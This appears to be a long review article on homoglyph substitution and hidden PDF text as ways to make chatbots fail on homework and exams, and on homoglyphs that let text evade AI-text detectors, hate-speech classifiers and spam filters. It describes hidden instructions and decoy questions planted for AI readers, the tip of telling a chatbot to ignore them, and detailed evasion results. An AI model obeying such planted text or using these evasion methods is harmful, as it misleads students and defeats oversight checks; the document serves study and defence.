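| Font 1 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Font 2 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Font 3 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 2 |
| Changing colours | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3 |
| Moving lines | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3 |
| Cloud blur | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4 |

Two of the rows conflict with the paper's discussion, where Nguyen and colleagues report about 90% for all four chatbots with moving lines and describe DeepSeek and Claude as near-perfect on the custom fonts. Whichever version is correct, a font that defeats one chatbot may not hinder another, and the font that worked best was also the hardest for people to read.

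Only the blur worked against all four. Nguyen and colleagues expect it to keep working because no single image contains the whole text in focus. A student could still take several screenshots with the pointer in different places, or record a video while moving it down the page. The blur would also be a serious obstacle for anyone who can't use a mouse.

### What altered text costs honest students

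Blind students usually use a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud. It works from code points, so it receives the same substituted characters as the chatbot but is much worse at recovering the word. PowerMapper's *Look alike unicode chars Screen reader compatibility* (2025) tested the word "cook" written as ϲоοk, with a Greek symbol for c, a Cyrillic о, a Greek omicron and an ordinary k. The table shows how some recent screen reader versions read it aloud.

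| Screen reader | What the user hears |
|---|---|
| NVDA 2025.3 (Windows) | "Omichron K" |
| JAWS 2025 (Windows) | "Omichron K" |
| VoiceOver, macOS 14.6 | "Oh kay" |
| VoiceOver, macOS 15.7 | Nothing |
| VoiceOver, iOS 17.7 | "Greek lunate sigma symbol, oh, omichron, kay" |
| VoiceOver, iOS 18.6 | The look-alikes are silent |

PowerMapper found problems in 98 combinations of screen reader and browser, going back to 2012. The newest versions of VoiceOver are in one respect worse than the older ones, because they skip the word silently and a user may not realise that it is missing. The test covers a single word with three of its four letters replaced, and a word with one Cyrillic letter might be read better. But a missing "not" or a garbled function name could make an assignment impossible to solve. The Eclectic Light Company's *When you shouldn’t use unconventional Unicode text* (2020) describes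 similar failures in the Mac's text-to-speech feature, which either did not read such words or read out the names of their code points.

This is also a legal problem. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the main standard for accessible web pages, gives the same fake "cook" as an example of a failure in *Technique F71*. Look-alike text fails the standard unless the page supplies a proper text alternative. According to the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), US state and local bodies must meet version 2.1 of the standard by April 2027 if they serve 50,000 people or more, and by April 2028 if they serve fewer. The rule covers public universities and, as *Creating a Legally Accessible Programming Course* (2026) points out, the files that lecturers upload to a course site.

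A clean text alternative would satisfy the standard, but any student could paste it into a chatbot. Giving a clean copy only to students who ask for one would miss some who need it. The University of Oregon's *AI Countermeasures and Accessibility* explains that some students need a screen reader only on bad days, perhaps in the middle of a quiz, and that others don't want to reveal a disability. The university also warns against images of text, which Salim and colleagues used to cover their deletions. Students with dyslexia or poor sight often change the font, size or colour of text, which they can't do with an image.

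Other students face smaller problems. A search for a term in a long assignment will miss any instance that contains a look-alike. *Data interference* (2025), a study of look-alikes in collections of text, notes that they can also disrupt machine translation, which would mainly affect students who are still learning English.

Copying from the assignment into a code editor can be worse, because the student can't see the mistake. Suppose the assignment asks for a function called "area" and the first letter is Cyrillic. Python allows Cyrillic letters in names, so a student who copies the name gets a program that runs. The grading script then looks for "area" in Latin letters and reports that no such function exists. A look-alike in a file name would produce a "file not found" error, and a look-alike bracket would stop the program from running. A teacher can avoid this by leaving names and sample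 code alone, but those are the places where a chatbot has the least context for working out the original character.

### Deterrence, detection and hidden changes

The case for altering assignments rests largely on the problems with trying to detect AI use. Shekhar and colleagues report that Vanderbilt University switched off the AI-text detector from Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism software, in August 2023, after calculating that wrongly flagging even 1% of its 75,000 papers a year would mean about 750 false accusations. Brookings (2026) adds that looking for unauthorised AI use takes time from teaching and damages teachers' relationships with students. Teachers can alter an assignment without accusing anyone. Salim and colleagues hope that the changes will make students check and correct what the chatbot writes, so that they learn something even if they cheat.

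We don't know whether altering assignments deters students from cheating, because participants in the Arizona study were told to use ChatGPT. The study measured how much worse their solutions became, but not whether fewer students would cheat or whether they would learn more.

The case against altering assignments is partly about trust. In *Deceptive Assessment Has No Place in Education*, Watkins argues that teachers who object to AI should discuss their reasons with students instead of setting traps for them. Watkins also expects the traps to fail, since students soon learn a prompt that bypasses them and newer models may ignore them. Traps can also catch the wrong students. According to the news site AfroTech, Gibson, at Alcorn State, changed one student's score after the student explained how her device's dark mode had affected the hidden text.

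Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, defend hidden changes under certain conditions. Their tool adds an invisible instruction that makes a chatbot remind the student to work independently and end its reply with a recognisable code. They want teachers to announce the policy at the start of term and to treat a match as a reason to talk to the student, not as proof. They also advise against hidden content that produces wrong answers, which is the purpose of homoglyph substitution in homework. A student who pastes in an assignment because they want a paragraph explained would get the same bad answer as one who wants the solution.

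Aiersilan and colleagues acknowledge that announcing the policy makes the hidden text easier to defeat. A student who has heard about the policy knows to tell the chatbot to ignore any instructions in the pasted text, which worked in nearly every trial in their tests. They accept this because they think the announcement deters more cheating than the hidden text catches, though they have not tested that in a classroom. An announcement is a bigger problem for a teacher who uses homoglyphs, because it would prompt every student to look for them, and in the Arizona study a few look-alikes had most of their effect when students didn't notice them.

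## Theory questions altered by one or a few characters

Theory homework in computer science consists mostly of short mathematical questions. These give a teacher fewer characters to alter than a programming assignment does, but changing a single digit can change the answer. In May 2026, Alexander and colleagues reported that they had fooled ChatGPT and Gemini on every question in their main test, usually within one or two attempts. But some of the chatbots' answers would lose a student very few marks, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the look-alikes from that of changing questions the chatbots had memorised.

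### Why disguise alone failed

The researchers began with a standard exercise, which asks students to prove or disprove that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is always irrational. They replaced more and more of its characters. ChatGPT and Gemini still answered correctly when nearly every character had been replaced and even people found the text hard to read.

They then deleted the word "rational" before "number", without disguising any characters, so that the question was about any nonzero number. The chatbots put the word back and proved the textbook statement. This is the wrong answer to the question as written, because √2 is nonzero and √2 × √2 = 2, which is rational. A generous marker might say that the chatbots had corrected an obvious slip, but the deletion had still produced a wrong verdict, which heavy disguise had failed to do.

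Alexander and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized such questions from textbooks and websites and use the memorized text to fill any gap. If a teacher only disguises the original question, the models can restore the correct characters. The teacher therefore has to change the question before disguising it, so that the models fill in the wrong characters.

### The method in four steps

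1. Find a part of the question that the chatbot restores from memory. If the teacher deletes a word and the chatbot answers as though it were still there, that part is a good target.
2. Change the question slightly, so that it tests the same skill but no longer matches the textbook. The exercise on irrational numbers contains no digits, so the researchers named the two numbers x and y and then asked about the product of 7x and y. A question that already contains numbers usually needs no rewording, only a different number.
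3. Find a look-alike that people can read and chatbots can't. The teacher pastes it into a chatbot in a question such as "What is 8?" and keeps it if the chatbot doesn't recognise the digit. Gemini failed to recognise one look-alike for 7 and one for 6.
4. Put the look-alike into the changed question and see whether the chatbot goes wrong. If it doesn't, try another version.

The researchers also built a small tool for making these substitutions. A teacher uploads a list of homoglyphs, selects a character in the question, picks a substitute and copies the result. The teacher still has to paste each version into the chatbot and judge the reply.

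According to the paper, the method works by making the tokeniser skip or misread characters. This is doubtful for current chatbots because their tokenisers generally pass on even unfamiliar characters as bytes. In one test, ChatGPT read four copies of the same look-alike as π, so the tokeniser almost certainly hadn't dropped them. The model more likely received the character and misinterpreted it.

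### The sample and the counts

The questions came from 12 homework assignments in a discrete mathematics course and cover logic, proofs, number theory and combinatorics. Many were originally from Kenneth Rosen's widely used textbook *Discrete Mathematics and Its Applications*. Of the 164 questions, the researchers excluded the 95 that contained pictures or diagrams and tested the other 69.

The researchers used ChatGPT and Gemini but don't name the versions. The method also worked on Claude, but they tried only a few questions there because Claude requires an account and they worried that saved prompts might make the method less effective. If they are right, ordinary use would also make it less effective, since students who paste in the homework while logged in to their own accounts save it there too.

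| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per question, mean | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| Attempts per question, range | 1 to 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Characters replaced, mean | 3.09 | 3.01 |
| Characters replaced, range | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

The researchers write that a single character was enough in most of their experiments. If so, the other questions must have needed about five or more on average, since the mean was about three.

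### Three altered questions

The paper prints replies to only a few questions, and these replies best show what the researchers mean by fooling a chatbot.

In the exercise on irrational numbers, ChatGPT overlooked the disguised 7 and proved that xy is irrational. The altered question asks about 7xy, but the claim is still true, because 7x is a nonzero rational number whenever x is. The proof hardly changes:

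Textbook: if xy were rational, then y = xy ÷ x would be rational too.

Altered: if 7xy were rational, then y = 7xy ÷ 7x would be rational too.

Either way, this contradicts the assumption that y is irrational. A marker might deduct a point for the missing 7 or take it for a copying error. A student who compared the reply with the question could correct it in seconds.

The jug puzzle starts with 8 gallons of water in an 8-gallon jug and two empty jugs that hold 5 and 3 gallons. Students have to prove or disprove that they can measure 4 gallons by pouring water from jug to jug. The researchers replaced the 8 with a look-alike of 6, and Gemini solved the puzzle for an 8-gallon jug, as in the textbook. But 4 gallons can also be measured with the smaller jug, in only three pours. The numbers below give the water in the large, middle and small jugs:

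(6, 0, 0) → (1, 5, 0) → (1, 2, 3) → (4, 2, 0)

The shortest solution with 8 gallons takes six pours:

(8, 0, 0) → (3, 5, 0) → (3, 2, 3) → (6, 2, 0) → (6, 0, 2) → (1, 5, 2) → (1, 4, 3)

Both solutions begin with the same three pours, so a student who copied the textbook solution would give the right verdict and describe pours that work, but with the wrong amounts of water. The teacher would probably notice, because the answer mentions an 8-gallon jug that isn't in the question. The altered digit is therefore more useful for detecting copying than for preventing it, though a student who found the textbook solution on a website would write the same thing.

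The same look-alike could have changed the correct answer if the researchers had put it elsewhere. Suppose the large jug stays at 8 gallons and the 5-gallon jug becomes a 6-gallon one. Pouring can then produce only eleven arrangements of the water, and none has 4 gallons in any jug. The correct answer becomes "disprove", but a chatbot that repeats the textbook solution would still say that it can be done. Nobody has reported testing this version.

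The series question did produce a wrong final answer. It asks for a formula for 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The researchers replaced the first numerator with a look-alike of 7. Since 7/2 is 3 more than 1/2, the sum grows by 3:

7/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 4 − 1/2ⁿ

ChatGPT read the look-alike 7 as a 1 and solved the textbook series, so its formula gives a result that is 3 too small for every n. But it also wrote that a couple of symbols seemed not to have rendered correctly. It restated the series before solving it, so a student who read the first lines of the reply could see 1/2 where the homework has 7/2.

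| Altered question | Textbook answer | Correct answer after the change | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7x instead of x | True | True | Left out the 7 |
| 6-gallon jug instead of 8 | Possible | Possible | Used an 8-gallon jug |
| First term 7/2 instead of 1/2 | 1 − 1/2ⁿ | 4 − 1/2ⁿ | Solved the textbook series |

Alexander and colleagues present all three as successes, so they evidently count a chatbot as fooled when it solves a different question from the one on the page, even if the verdict is right. They don't state a scoring rule or report how many of the 69 questions ended with a wrong verdict. A teacher who gives most of the marks for the verdict could count far fewer than 69 successes.

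### Why four look-alikes did less than one

Replacing more characters sometimes made the question easier. When the researchers replaced all four visible numerators of the series with the look-alike of 7, ChatGPT read each one as π and moved it outside the brackets, which leads to

π(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = π(1 − 1/2ⁿ)

The right answer is 7(1 − 1/2ⁿ), so the student only has to write 7 instead of π.

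With one strange numerator, the ordinary 1s in the other terms and the model's memory of the textbook both suggest that it should be a 1. With four identical strange numerators, there are no ordinary numerators to compare them with. The model can treat the repeated symbol as an unknown constant and do the algebra correctly without knowing its value. However, the two versions also involve different sums, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the number of look-alikes.

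A look-alike also does little harm where a digit serves only as a label. One question asks for a grammar, a set of rules for generating strings, that produces n zeros followed by 2n ones. Disguising a 0 or a 1 had no useful effect, because the rules have the same form whatever the symbols are. The researchers then replaced the 2 in the exponent with a look-alike of 7. ChatGPT dropped it and wrote a rule that adds a single 1 for each 0:

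S → 0S1 | ε

(The ε means that S can also become nothing, which ends the string.) That rule needs seven 1s for the altered question and two for the original, so the reply is wrong for both. ChatGPT therefore can't have reached this answer by restoring the original exercise, though strings with equal numbers of zeros and ones are a standard textbook example.

### Can every question be made to fail?

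Alexander and colleagues conclude that their method can fool all modern language models. However, they kept trying versions of a question until one worked and mention no preset limit on attempts, so even a weak attack would eventually succeed.

The number of attempts is therefore better evidence than the perfect score, and it is low. Misleading ChatGPT took a mean of 1.54 attempts per question, or about 106 attempts for the 69 questions, a success rate of 65%. Gemini took about 115 attempts, a success rate of 60%. The published means, maximums and standard deviations also imply that the first attempt worked on at least 46 of the 69 questions for ChatGPT and at least 39 for Gemini. A teacher using the same chatbots at the time could probably have found a version of a question that misled them without much work.

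These figures don't show that the look-alikes misled the chatbots. The smallest number of replaced characters was zero for both chatbots, so at least one "fooled" question for each contained no look-alikes. Either the change of wording alone misled the chatbot, or the chatbot couldn't answer the original question.

The researchers report no control in which they asked each changed question in ordinary characters, with a plain 7 in front of the x, so their results don't show how much the disguise adds. Other studies have found that openly changing a famous problem can be enough to cause failure. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles by changing a few words. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday (Friday is the name of his horse). In the changed version he leaves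 on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the changed ones. Models that had memorised a riddle more thoroughly were more likely to get its changed version wrong.

None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode, which might have helped them. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, solved 59.7% of 149 classic puzzles that had been altered without disguise, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but even o3 failed on about two fifths of the puzzles.

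Ordinary exercises seem to be less vulnerable than riddles. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on 1,000 school mathematics problems fell by only 1.3 percentage points after changes such as different names or numbers, according to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026). Larger changes reduce accuracy more. *MATH-Perturb* (2025), which Alexander and colleagues cite to support their explanation, describes models that applied a memorised technique to altered competition-style problems without checking whether it still fitted. That study also included simple changes as a control.

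The jug puzzle is a famous brainteaser, so a plain 6 might have misled Gemini as well. A plain 7 in front of an x probably would not have misled ChatGPT, but nobody tested this. The clearest signs that the look-alikes mattered are in ChatGPT's replies to the series question, where it read one as π and reported symbols that hadn't rendered, since an ordinary 7 would give no reason for either response.

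The size of the sample is slightly uncertain. The text describes a test of 69 questions, but the captions for the charts of attempts and replaced characters give the number as 164, probably because they repeat the wording of an earlier chart showing the lengths of all 164 questions. The paper also doesn't give the code points of the look-alikes, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

The researchers don't report retesting the successful versions, either. Companies regularly replace the models behind their chatbots, and *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) cautions against assuming that even an unchanged model performs the same at different times. An altered homework question also has to fool the chatbot repeatedly, since many students may paste it in. If it succeeds nine times out of ten and 30 students try it, the chance that all 30 get a wrong answer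 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. On average, three of them would get a correct solution, which they could share.

No students took part, unlike in the study of programming assignments by Salim and colleagues. The researchers themselves judged that the look-alikes were easy to read. A student who misreads the disguised 6 would solve the wrong problem without having cheated.

### Giving the chatbot a different question

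The failed first experiments on the irrational-number exercise fit the view of researchers at Arizona State University that small character edits are now too weak. Their system, DoPE, which they described in January 2026, leaves the visible page of an exam alone and changes the text that software extracts from the file. The chatbot receives a complete, normal-looking question with no damaged characters to repair.

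This is possible because a PDF file stores a character's appearance separately from its meaning. The page contains a numeric code for each character, and the font determines the shape drawn for that code. A separate table, called ToUnicode, maps each code to text so that people can search and copy the document. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) gives the example of a code that is drawn as R but mapped to A, so a reader sees R while a program that extracts the text gets A. A homoglyph works the other way round, because the code point is the one the author typed and its shape misleads the reader.

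DoPE combines this remapping with hidden instructions, for example in white text of size zero, and with layers placed over the text. It also has a version for web pages. A language model writes a decoy for each question, usually with a wrong answer chosen in advance. In one example, the question on the page is about the capital of France, with the options Paris, London, Berlin and Rome. The decoy is about where the 2012 Olympics took place, so a chatbot that reads it will choose London. In an essay question about the economic impact of the Industrial Revolution, the decoy might change "economic" to "social".

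The developers tested DoPE on 1,826 exams, averaging 12 questions each, and four models: GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models refused or gave unusable output in 96.3% of cases. When they answered, the full system recognised 91.4% of the AI-assisted responses by their decoy answers, but it also flagged 8.7% of the honest responses, many of them because a student had independently chosen the same wrong answer. The developers want teachers to treat a flag only as a reason to look more closely. Twelve graduate students who compared altered and unaltered exams identified the altered one 51.3% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

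The 96.3% figure averages the results of the best version of DoPE for each model. A teacher can't know which model a student will use, but a single version used for all four models still averages about 94%. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 have identical prevention rates, down to the decimal, for every method and every type of question. Separate tests would be unlikely to produce identical results, so the figures for at least one of the two models are doubtful.

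Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *INTEGRITYSHIELD*, tested a closely related system from the same group and, unlike the homoglyph study, also measured how the models did on unaltered exams. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 94% to 97% of the questions correctly in the original exams and about 3% to 8% in the altered ones, so the low scores are due to the alteration and not to hard questions. But the test covered only 30 exams, and one result conflicts with the DoPE study. Hidden instructions alone stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5.8% of the exams here, while in the DoPE study they stopped the same model in 60.5% to 68.0% of cases, depending on the type of question. The strength of these methods must depend heavily on details such as the exact hidden text and the prompt.

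Independent tests confirm that current AI products can read text from a PDF that differs from what the page shows. Liu and Ming built 25 kinds of PDF with this mismatch and gave them to seven commercial AI services. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12 of the 25, and the worst to 21. The result depended mainly on the software that reads the file, so the same model could receive different text through a company's website than through its programming interface. In one chat service, the hidden content had no effect in short PDFs but did in longer ones, perhaps because the service switched from reading images of the pages to extracting their text. Hidden content might therefore protect a ten-page exam but not a one-page quiz.

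Screenshots are the main weakness, as they are for homoglyphs. DoPE's developers acknowledge this, but their figures for it are inconsistent. Their table gives a detection rate of 2.3% for screenshots, which it describes as a fall of 9.1 points from 91.4%. Either the 2.3 or the 9.1 has probably lost an 8, so the true rate is either 2.3% or 82.3%. The lower figure better fits the developers' statement that the gap between page and text largely disappears in a screenshot. A screenshot adds about 30 seconds of work for a 20-question exam, while retyping it takes about 18 minutes.

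Arizona State University's *Outsmarting AI in the classroom* (2026) says the easiest way to cheat is to photograph the exam. It also describes how Vivek Gupta, who leads the group, used IntegrityShield in his own language processing course, where students did better in device-free exams and came to office hours more often. Gupta introduced clear rules on AI at the same time, and the article gives no figures or comparison with another class, so the improvement may have come from the rules.

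If a student uploads the exam file, DoPE's decoy stays hidden. If the student copies a question from a remapped PDF and pastes it into the chat box, the decoy appears there in plain letters, and a question about the Olympics where the exam asked about France is easy to notice. A pasted homoglyph, by contrast, still looks like the character on the page. Screen readers also depend on the extracted text, so a blind student could hear DoPE's decoy instead of the question. DoPE's developers say they designed it not to interfere with such software, but they also advise teachers to involve disability services and have the altered files checked for accessibility.

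## Detectors of AI-written text, hate speech and spam

Replacing a few letters with look-alikes can get a text past an AI-text detector, a hate-speech classifier or a spam filter, even when a current chatbot reads the text correctly. Many of these programs build on BERT or RoBERTa, which capture less information about spelling than current chatbots do. The programs also output only a score, so they have to compute it directly from the altered tokens and can't first write out a clean copy of the text, as a chatbot can.

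AI-text detectors have another weakness that a better language model would not fix. Many of them measure how predictable a text is, and a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word is hard to predict even for a model that can identify the intended word.

### How a few letters make machine text look human

Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing is usually more predictable than a person's. Detectors measure this with perplexity. For a text of N tokens, let p(tᵢ) be the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. Then

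perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ))

If every token has a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5, as if the model had to pick from five equally likely tokens each time. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a large test of detectors, used Llama 7B to measure the perplexity of several kinds of text. The average was 5.01 for GPT-4's texts and 9.09 for texts by people. A simple detector could therefore label any text with a perplexity below 7 as machine-written.

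Suppose a machine-written text has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1/5. Someone swaps one letter in each of five words. Each of these words becomes three tokens instead of one, and the model gives each new token a probability of 1/1,000.

| | Before | After five swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with probability 1/5 | 100 | 95 |
| Tokens with probability 1/1,000 | 0 | 15 |
| Perplexity | 5.0 | 10.3 |

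The text now looks less predictable than the average human text, although 95 of its 100 original tokens are unchanged. Every swap creates three improbable tokens, each of which adds 6.9 to the sum, while an ordinary token adds 1.6.

The probability of 1/1,000 is invented, but Wolff and Wolff (2020), in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, found the same kind of shift in real texts. They had a small version of GPT-2 rank its guesses for each next word. On average, the actual word was the model's 14th guess in machine-written texts, its 128th in human ones, and its 371st in machine-written texts with homoglyphs. The altered texts were therefore further from normal human writing than the unaltered machine texts. A detector with a single threshold still labels them human, because it checks only whether a text is predictable enough to have come from a machine.

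Other detectors learn from labelled examples instead of calculating perplexity. Creo and Pudasaini plotted the vectors that one of these, a RoBERTa classifier called ArguGPT, computes just before its decision. Unaltered human and machine texts formed two separate clusters. When homoglyphs replaced 10% of the characters, both kinds of text fell into a third cluster, where the classifier had not learned to separate them.

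### From 97% to almost nothing

Wolff and Wolff tested a RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had released to detect GPT-2's writing. It flagged 97.44% of 5,000 GPT-2 texts. When they replaced 1.5% of the characters with homoglyphs, it flagged between 13.6% and 42.3%, depending on which letters they replaced. When they replaced every instance of two common letters, it flagged 0.26%.

One of the substitutes, an accented letter that any reader would notice, reduced recall to 18.1%, compared with 16.1% for an exact look-alike of the same letter. Apparently, any unusual character affects the detector, and the resemblance matters only for hiding the change from people. Ordinary misspellings in 5% of the words were less effective, reducing recall to 22.68%.

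Most of the altered texts also evaded a second detector, GROVER, which had not been used to choose the letters. It labelled 19 of 20 texts machine-written before the swaps and four afterwards. Both tests used only machine-written text, so they don't show how the detectors would classify a person's writing with the same swaps.

### Twelve detectors on the same texts

Dugan and colleagues' benchmark contains more than six million texts. Eleven language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, wrote texts in eight genres, such as news, recipes and poetry, and the researchers altered these texts in 11 ways. They set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of human texts, then measured how much machine-written text it caught. In the homoglyph test, they replaced every character that had a look-alike on their list, so the results show the effect of very heavy substitution.

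| Detector | Type | Caught, unaltered | Caught, with homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base (GPT-2) | Trained classifier | 59.1% | 7.6% |
| RoBERTa large (GPT-2) | Trained classifier | 56.7% | 21.3% |
| RoBERTa (ChatGPT) | Trained classifier | 44.8% | 0.0% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 70.9% | 59.3% |
| GLTR | Word probabilities | 62.6% | 24.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Word probabilities | 73.6% | 51.4% |
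| LLMDet | Word probabilities | 35.0% | 40.6% |
| Binoculars | Word probabilities | 79.6% | 37.7% |
| GPTZero | Commercial | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| Originality | Commercial | 85.0% | 9.3% |
| Winston | Commercial | 71.0% | 26.3% |
| ZeroGPT | Commercial | 65.5% | 82.4% |

Originality was the best detector on unaltered text and one of the worst on altered text. RADAR's performance fell much less, which Dugan and colleagues attribute to its training against a program that rewrote texts to evade detection. ZeroGPT's scores aren't comparable with the others because it could not meet the 5% false-positive target and wrongly flagged about half of the human-written recipes and encyclopaedia articles.

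GPTZero's score barely changed. It also scored exactly 66.2% for each of three other changes to the text (invisible characters, extra spaces and extra paragraph breaks), so it probably removed all of these before scoring. The researchers tested the commercial products in January 2024, and the companies may have changed them since. A writer who doesn't know which detector a school uses can't tell from these results whether homoglyphs would help.

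### When the human texts contain homoglyphs too

Creo and Pudasaini replaced randomly chosen characters with homoglyphs in human texts as well as machine-written ones. They ran seven detectors on five datasets, each with 1,000 human and 1,000 machine-written texts, and scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The average over all detectors and datasets fell from 0.64 to 0.17 when 5% of the characters were replaced, and to 0.01 at 20%.

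The table shows results averaged across essays, stories, news articles and scientific abstracts. The last column shows the verdict each detector tended to give as substitution became heavy.

| Detector | Unaltered | 5% replaced | 20% replaced | Usual verdict on heavily altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguGPT | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Human |
| Binoculars | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.01 | Human |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.00 | Human |
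| Ghostbuster | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.05 | Machine |
| DetectGPT | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.08 | Machine |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.06 | Human |

A score near 0 can therefore mean two very different things for a writer. Ghostbuster labelled more texts human when few characters had changed, but flagged nearly everything under heavier substitution. Someone who used it to evade detection could overdo the swaps and get caught, and an honest writer whose text contained the same characters would get the same verdict. (DetectGPT and OpenAI's detector did so badly on unaltered text that their later scores add little.)

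The choice of measure matters here. In one test, a detector that labelled almost everything machine-written had a respectable F1 score of 0.67. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that deserve it, with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Half of the texts were machine-written, so a program that flagged every text would have 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. The correlation coefficient for the same test was 0.08.

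The seventh detector looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a company can add while its model is writing. In the version that Creo and Pudasaini tested, each token determines a "green" list of tokens that the model should favour next. The detector counts the green tokens and compares the total with chance:

z = (green tokens − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens and γ is the share that would be green by chance. If γ is 1/2, a 200-token text with 150 green tokens has a z of 7.1, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence, while one with 110 has a z of 1.4. One swapped letter can damage the pattern in two places, by changing its own token and the green list for the next token. The correlation coefficient fell to 0.18 at 5% replacement and −0.01 at 10%.

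Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Stumbling Blocks*, found the same kind of watermark almost immune to homoglyphs. The two results probably differ because Wang and colleagues swapped only a few characters in texts of about 120 tokens, while 5% of a 200-token text is roughly 40 characters.

### Why a recent detector held up better

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, from October 2026, reports much less damage. The share of machine-written texts missed by its RoBERTa detector levelled off at 41% once 20% of the characters were changed. Wolff and Wolff's detector, also a version of RoBERTa, missed between 58% and 86% with only 1.5% of the characters changed. The number of swaps can't explain the difference, because the detector that missed fewer texts was tested with more swaps.

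The most likely explanation is that the newer detector is biased towards labelling text as machine-written. At its normal threshold it wrongly flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts, so homoglyphs must change its score a lot before it labels a text human. When the researchers raised the threshold until it stopped flagging the abstracts, 97% of the texts with homoglyphs went undetected. But it then caught only 1.2% of unaltered machine-written texts, so most of the altered ones would have gone undetected without homoglyphs. The study has no result for a reasonable threshold in between, such as one with the 5% false alarm rate that Dugan and colleagues allowed. The 41% figure is therefore weak evidence that newer detectors resist homoglyphs.

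Familiar text may also have helped, since the researchers trained and tested the detector on the same collection, M4. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier withstood a few swaps when they had trained it on text from the same language model and on the same topics as the test texts. SimpleAI's detector, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, also withstood a few swaps, while OpenAI's older detectors did badly. This protection seems limited, however, because SimpleAI's detector (listed as "RoBERTa (ChatGPT)" in the first table) caught nothing when every replaceable character had changed.

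The levelling off at 41% is harder to explain. At 20% substitution, the detector's average score was 0.59 out of 1, and it still flagged 59% of the texts. These figures would match if nearly every text scored close to 0 or 1. Some texts would then flip to "human" after a moderate number of swaps, while others would stay "machine" however many letters changed. Nobody has examined what distinguishes the two groups. The paper suggests that homoglyphs produce rare or unknown tokens, but RoBERTa's byte-based tokeniser never produces unknown ones.

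The same study tested a detector that uses verbs to follow the sequence of events in a text, in the hope that this would depend less on spelling. With 30% of characters replaced, the program still found verbs in most texts, but 70% of the events it extracted had changed, and it gave no sign that anything was wrong. Even on unaltered text, the detector was hardly better than chance.

### Can the disguise give the writer away?

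Software can easily find a Cyrillic letter in an English word, so a detector could in principle use the substitution as evidence. Wang and colleagues scored detectors by the probability that they would rate a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one, where guessing gives 50%. Two to six edits per text, either typos or homoglyphs, pushed most detectors below 50%, and heavier substitution brought some of those based on word probabilities close to zero. Those detectors rated almost every altered machine text as more human than the unaltered human texts, so they would have caught the altered texts if they had also flagged text that was far too unpredictable.

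Nine teams later spent three months competing to build detectors that could withstand all of RAID's attacks. The organisers gave them training texts and the code that had produced the altered versions (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*). Homoglyphs were still the hardest of the 11 attacks. The detectors caught 49.2% of machine-written texts on average, with large differences between entries.

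| Entry | Approach | Caught, unaltered | Caught, with homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos v1.0.2 | Classifier trained for the contest | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Pangram | Normalises all incoming text | 99.3% | 91.9% |
| LuxVeri | RoBERTa trained on RAID texts | 81.3% | 90.4% |
| MOSAIC-4 | Word probabilities from four models | 75.2% | 86.6% |
| CNLP-NITS-PP | Looks for tampering, then cleans the text | 46.7% | 20.8% |
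| 1-800-SHARED-TASKS | No cleaning and no RAID training | 57.1% | 3.0% |

LuxVeri's and MOSAIC's detectors caught more machine-written texts with homoglyphs than without. The entry that first checked for tampering did badly, so either it missed the homoglyphs or its cleaning step failed to repair them. The scores cover only machine-written texts, so they don't measure how often these detectors would wrongly flag human writing that happened to contain homoglyphs.

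Pangram's commercial detector, like GPTZero, seems to handle homoglyphs by cleaning the text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) presents a detector from October 2026 that also relies on cleaning, and lists RAID's homoglyph attack as "fully neutralised". If the cleaning works, homoglyph substitution neither protects the writer nor counts as evidence of AI use.

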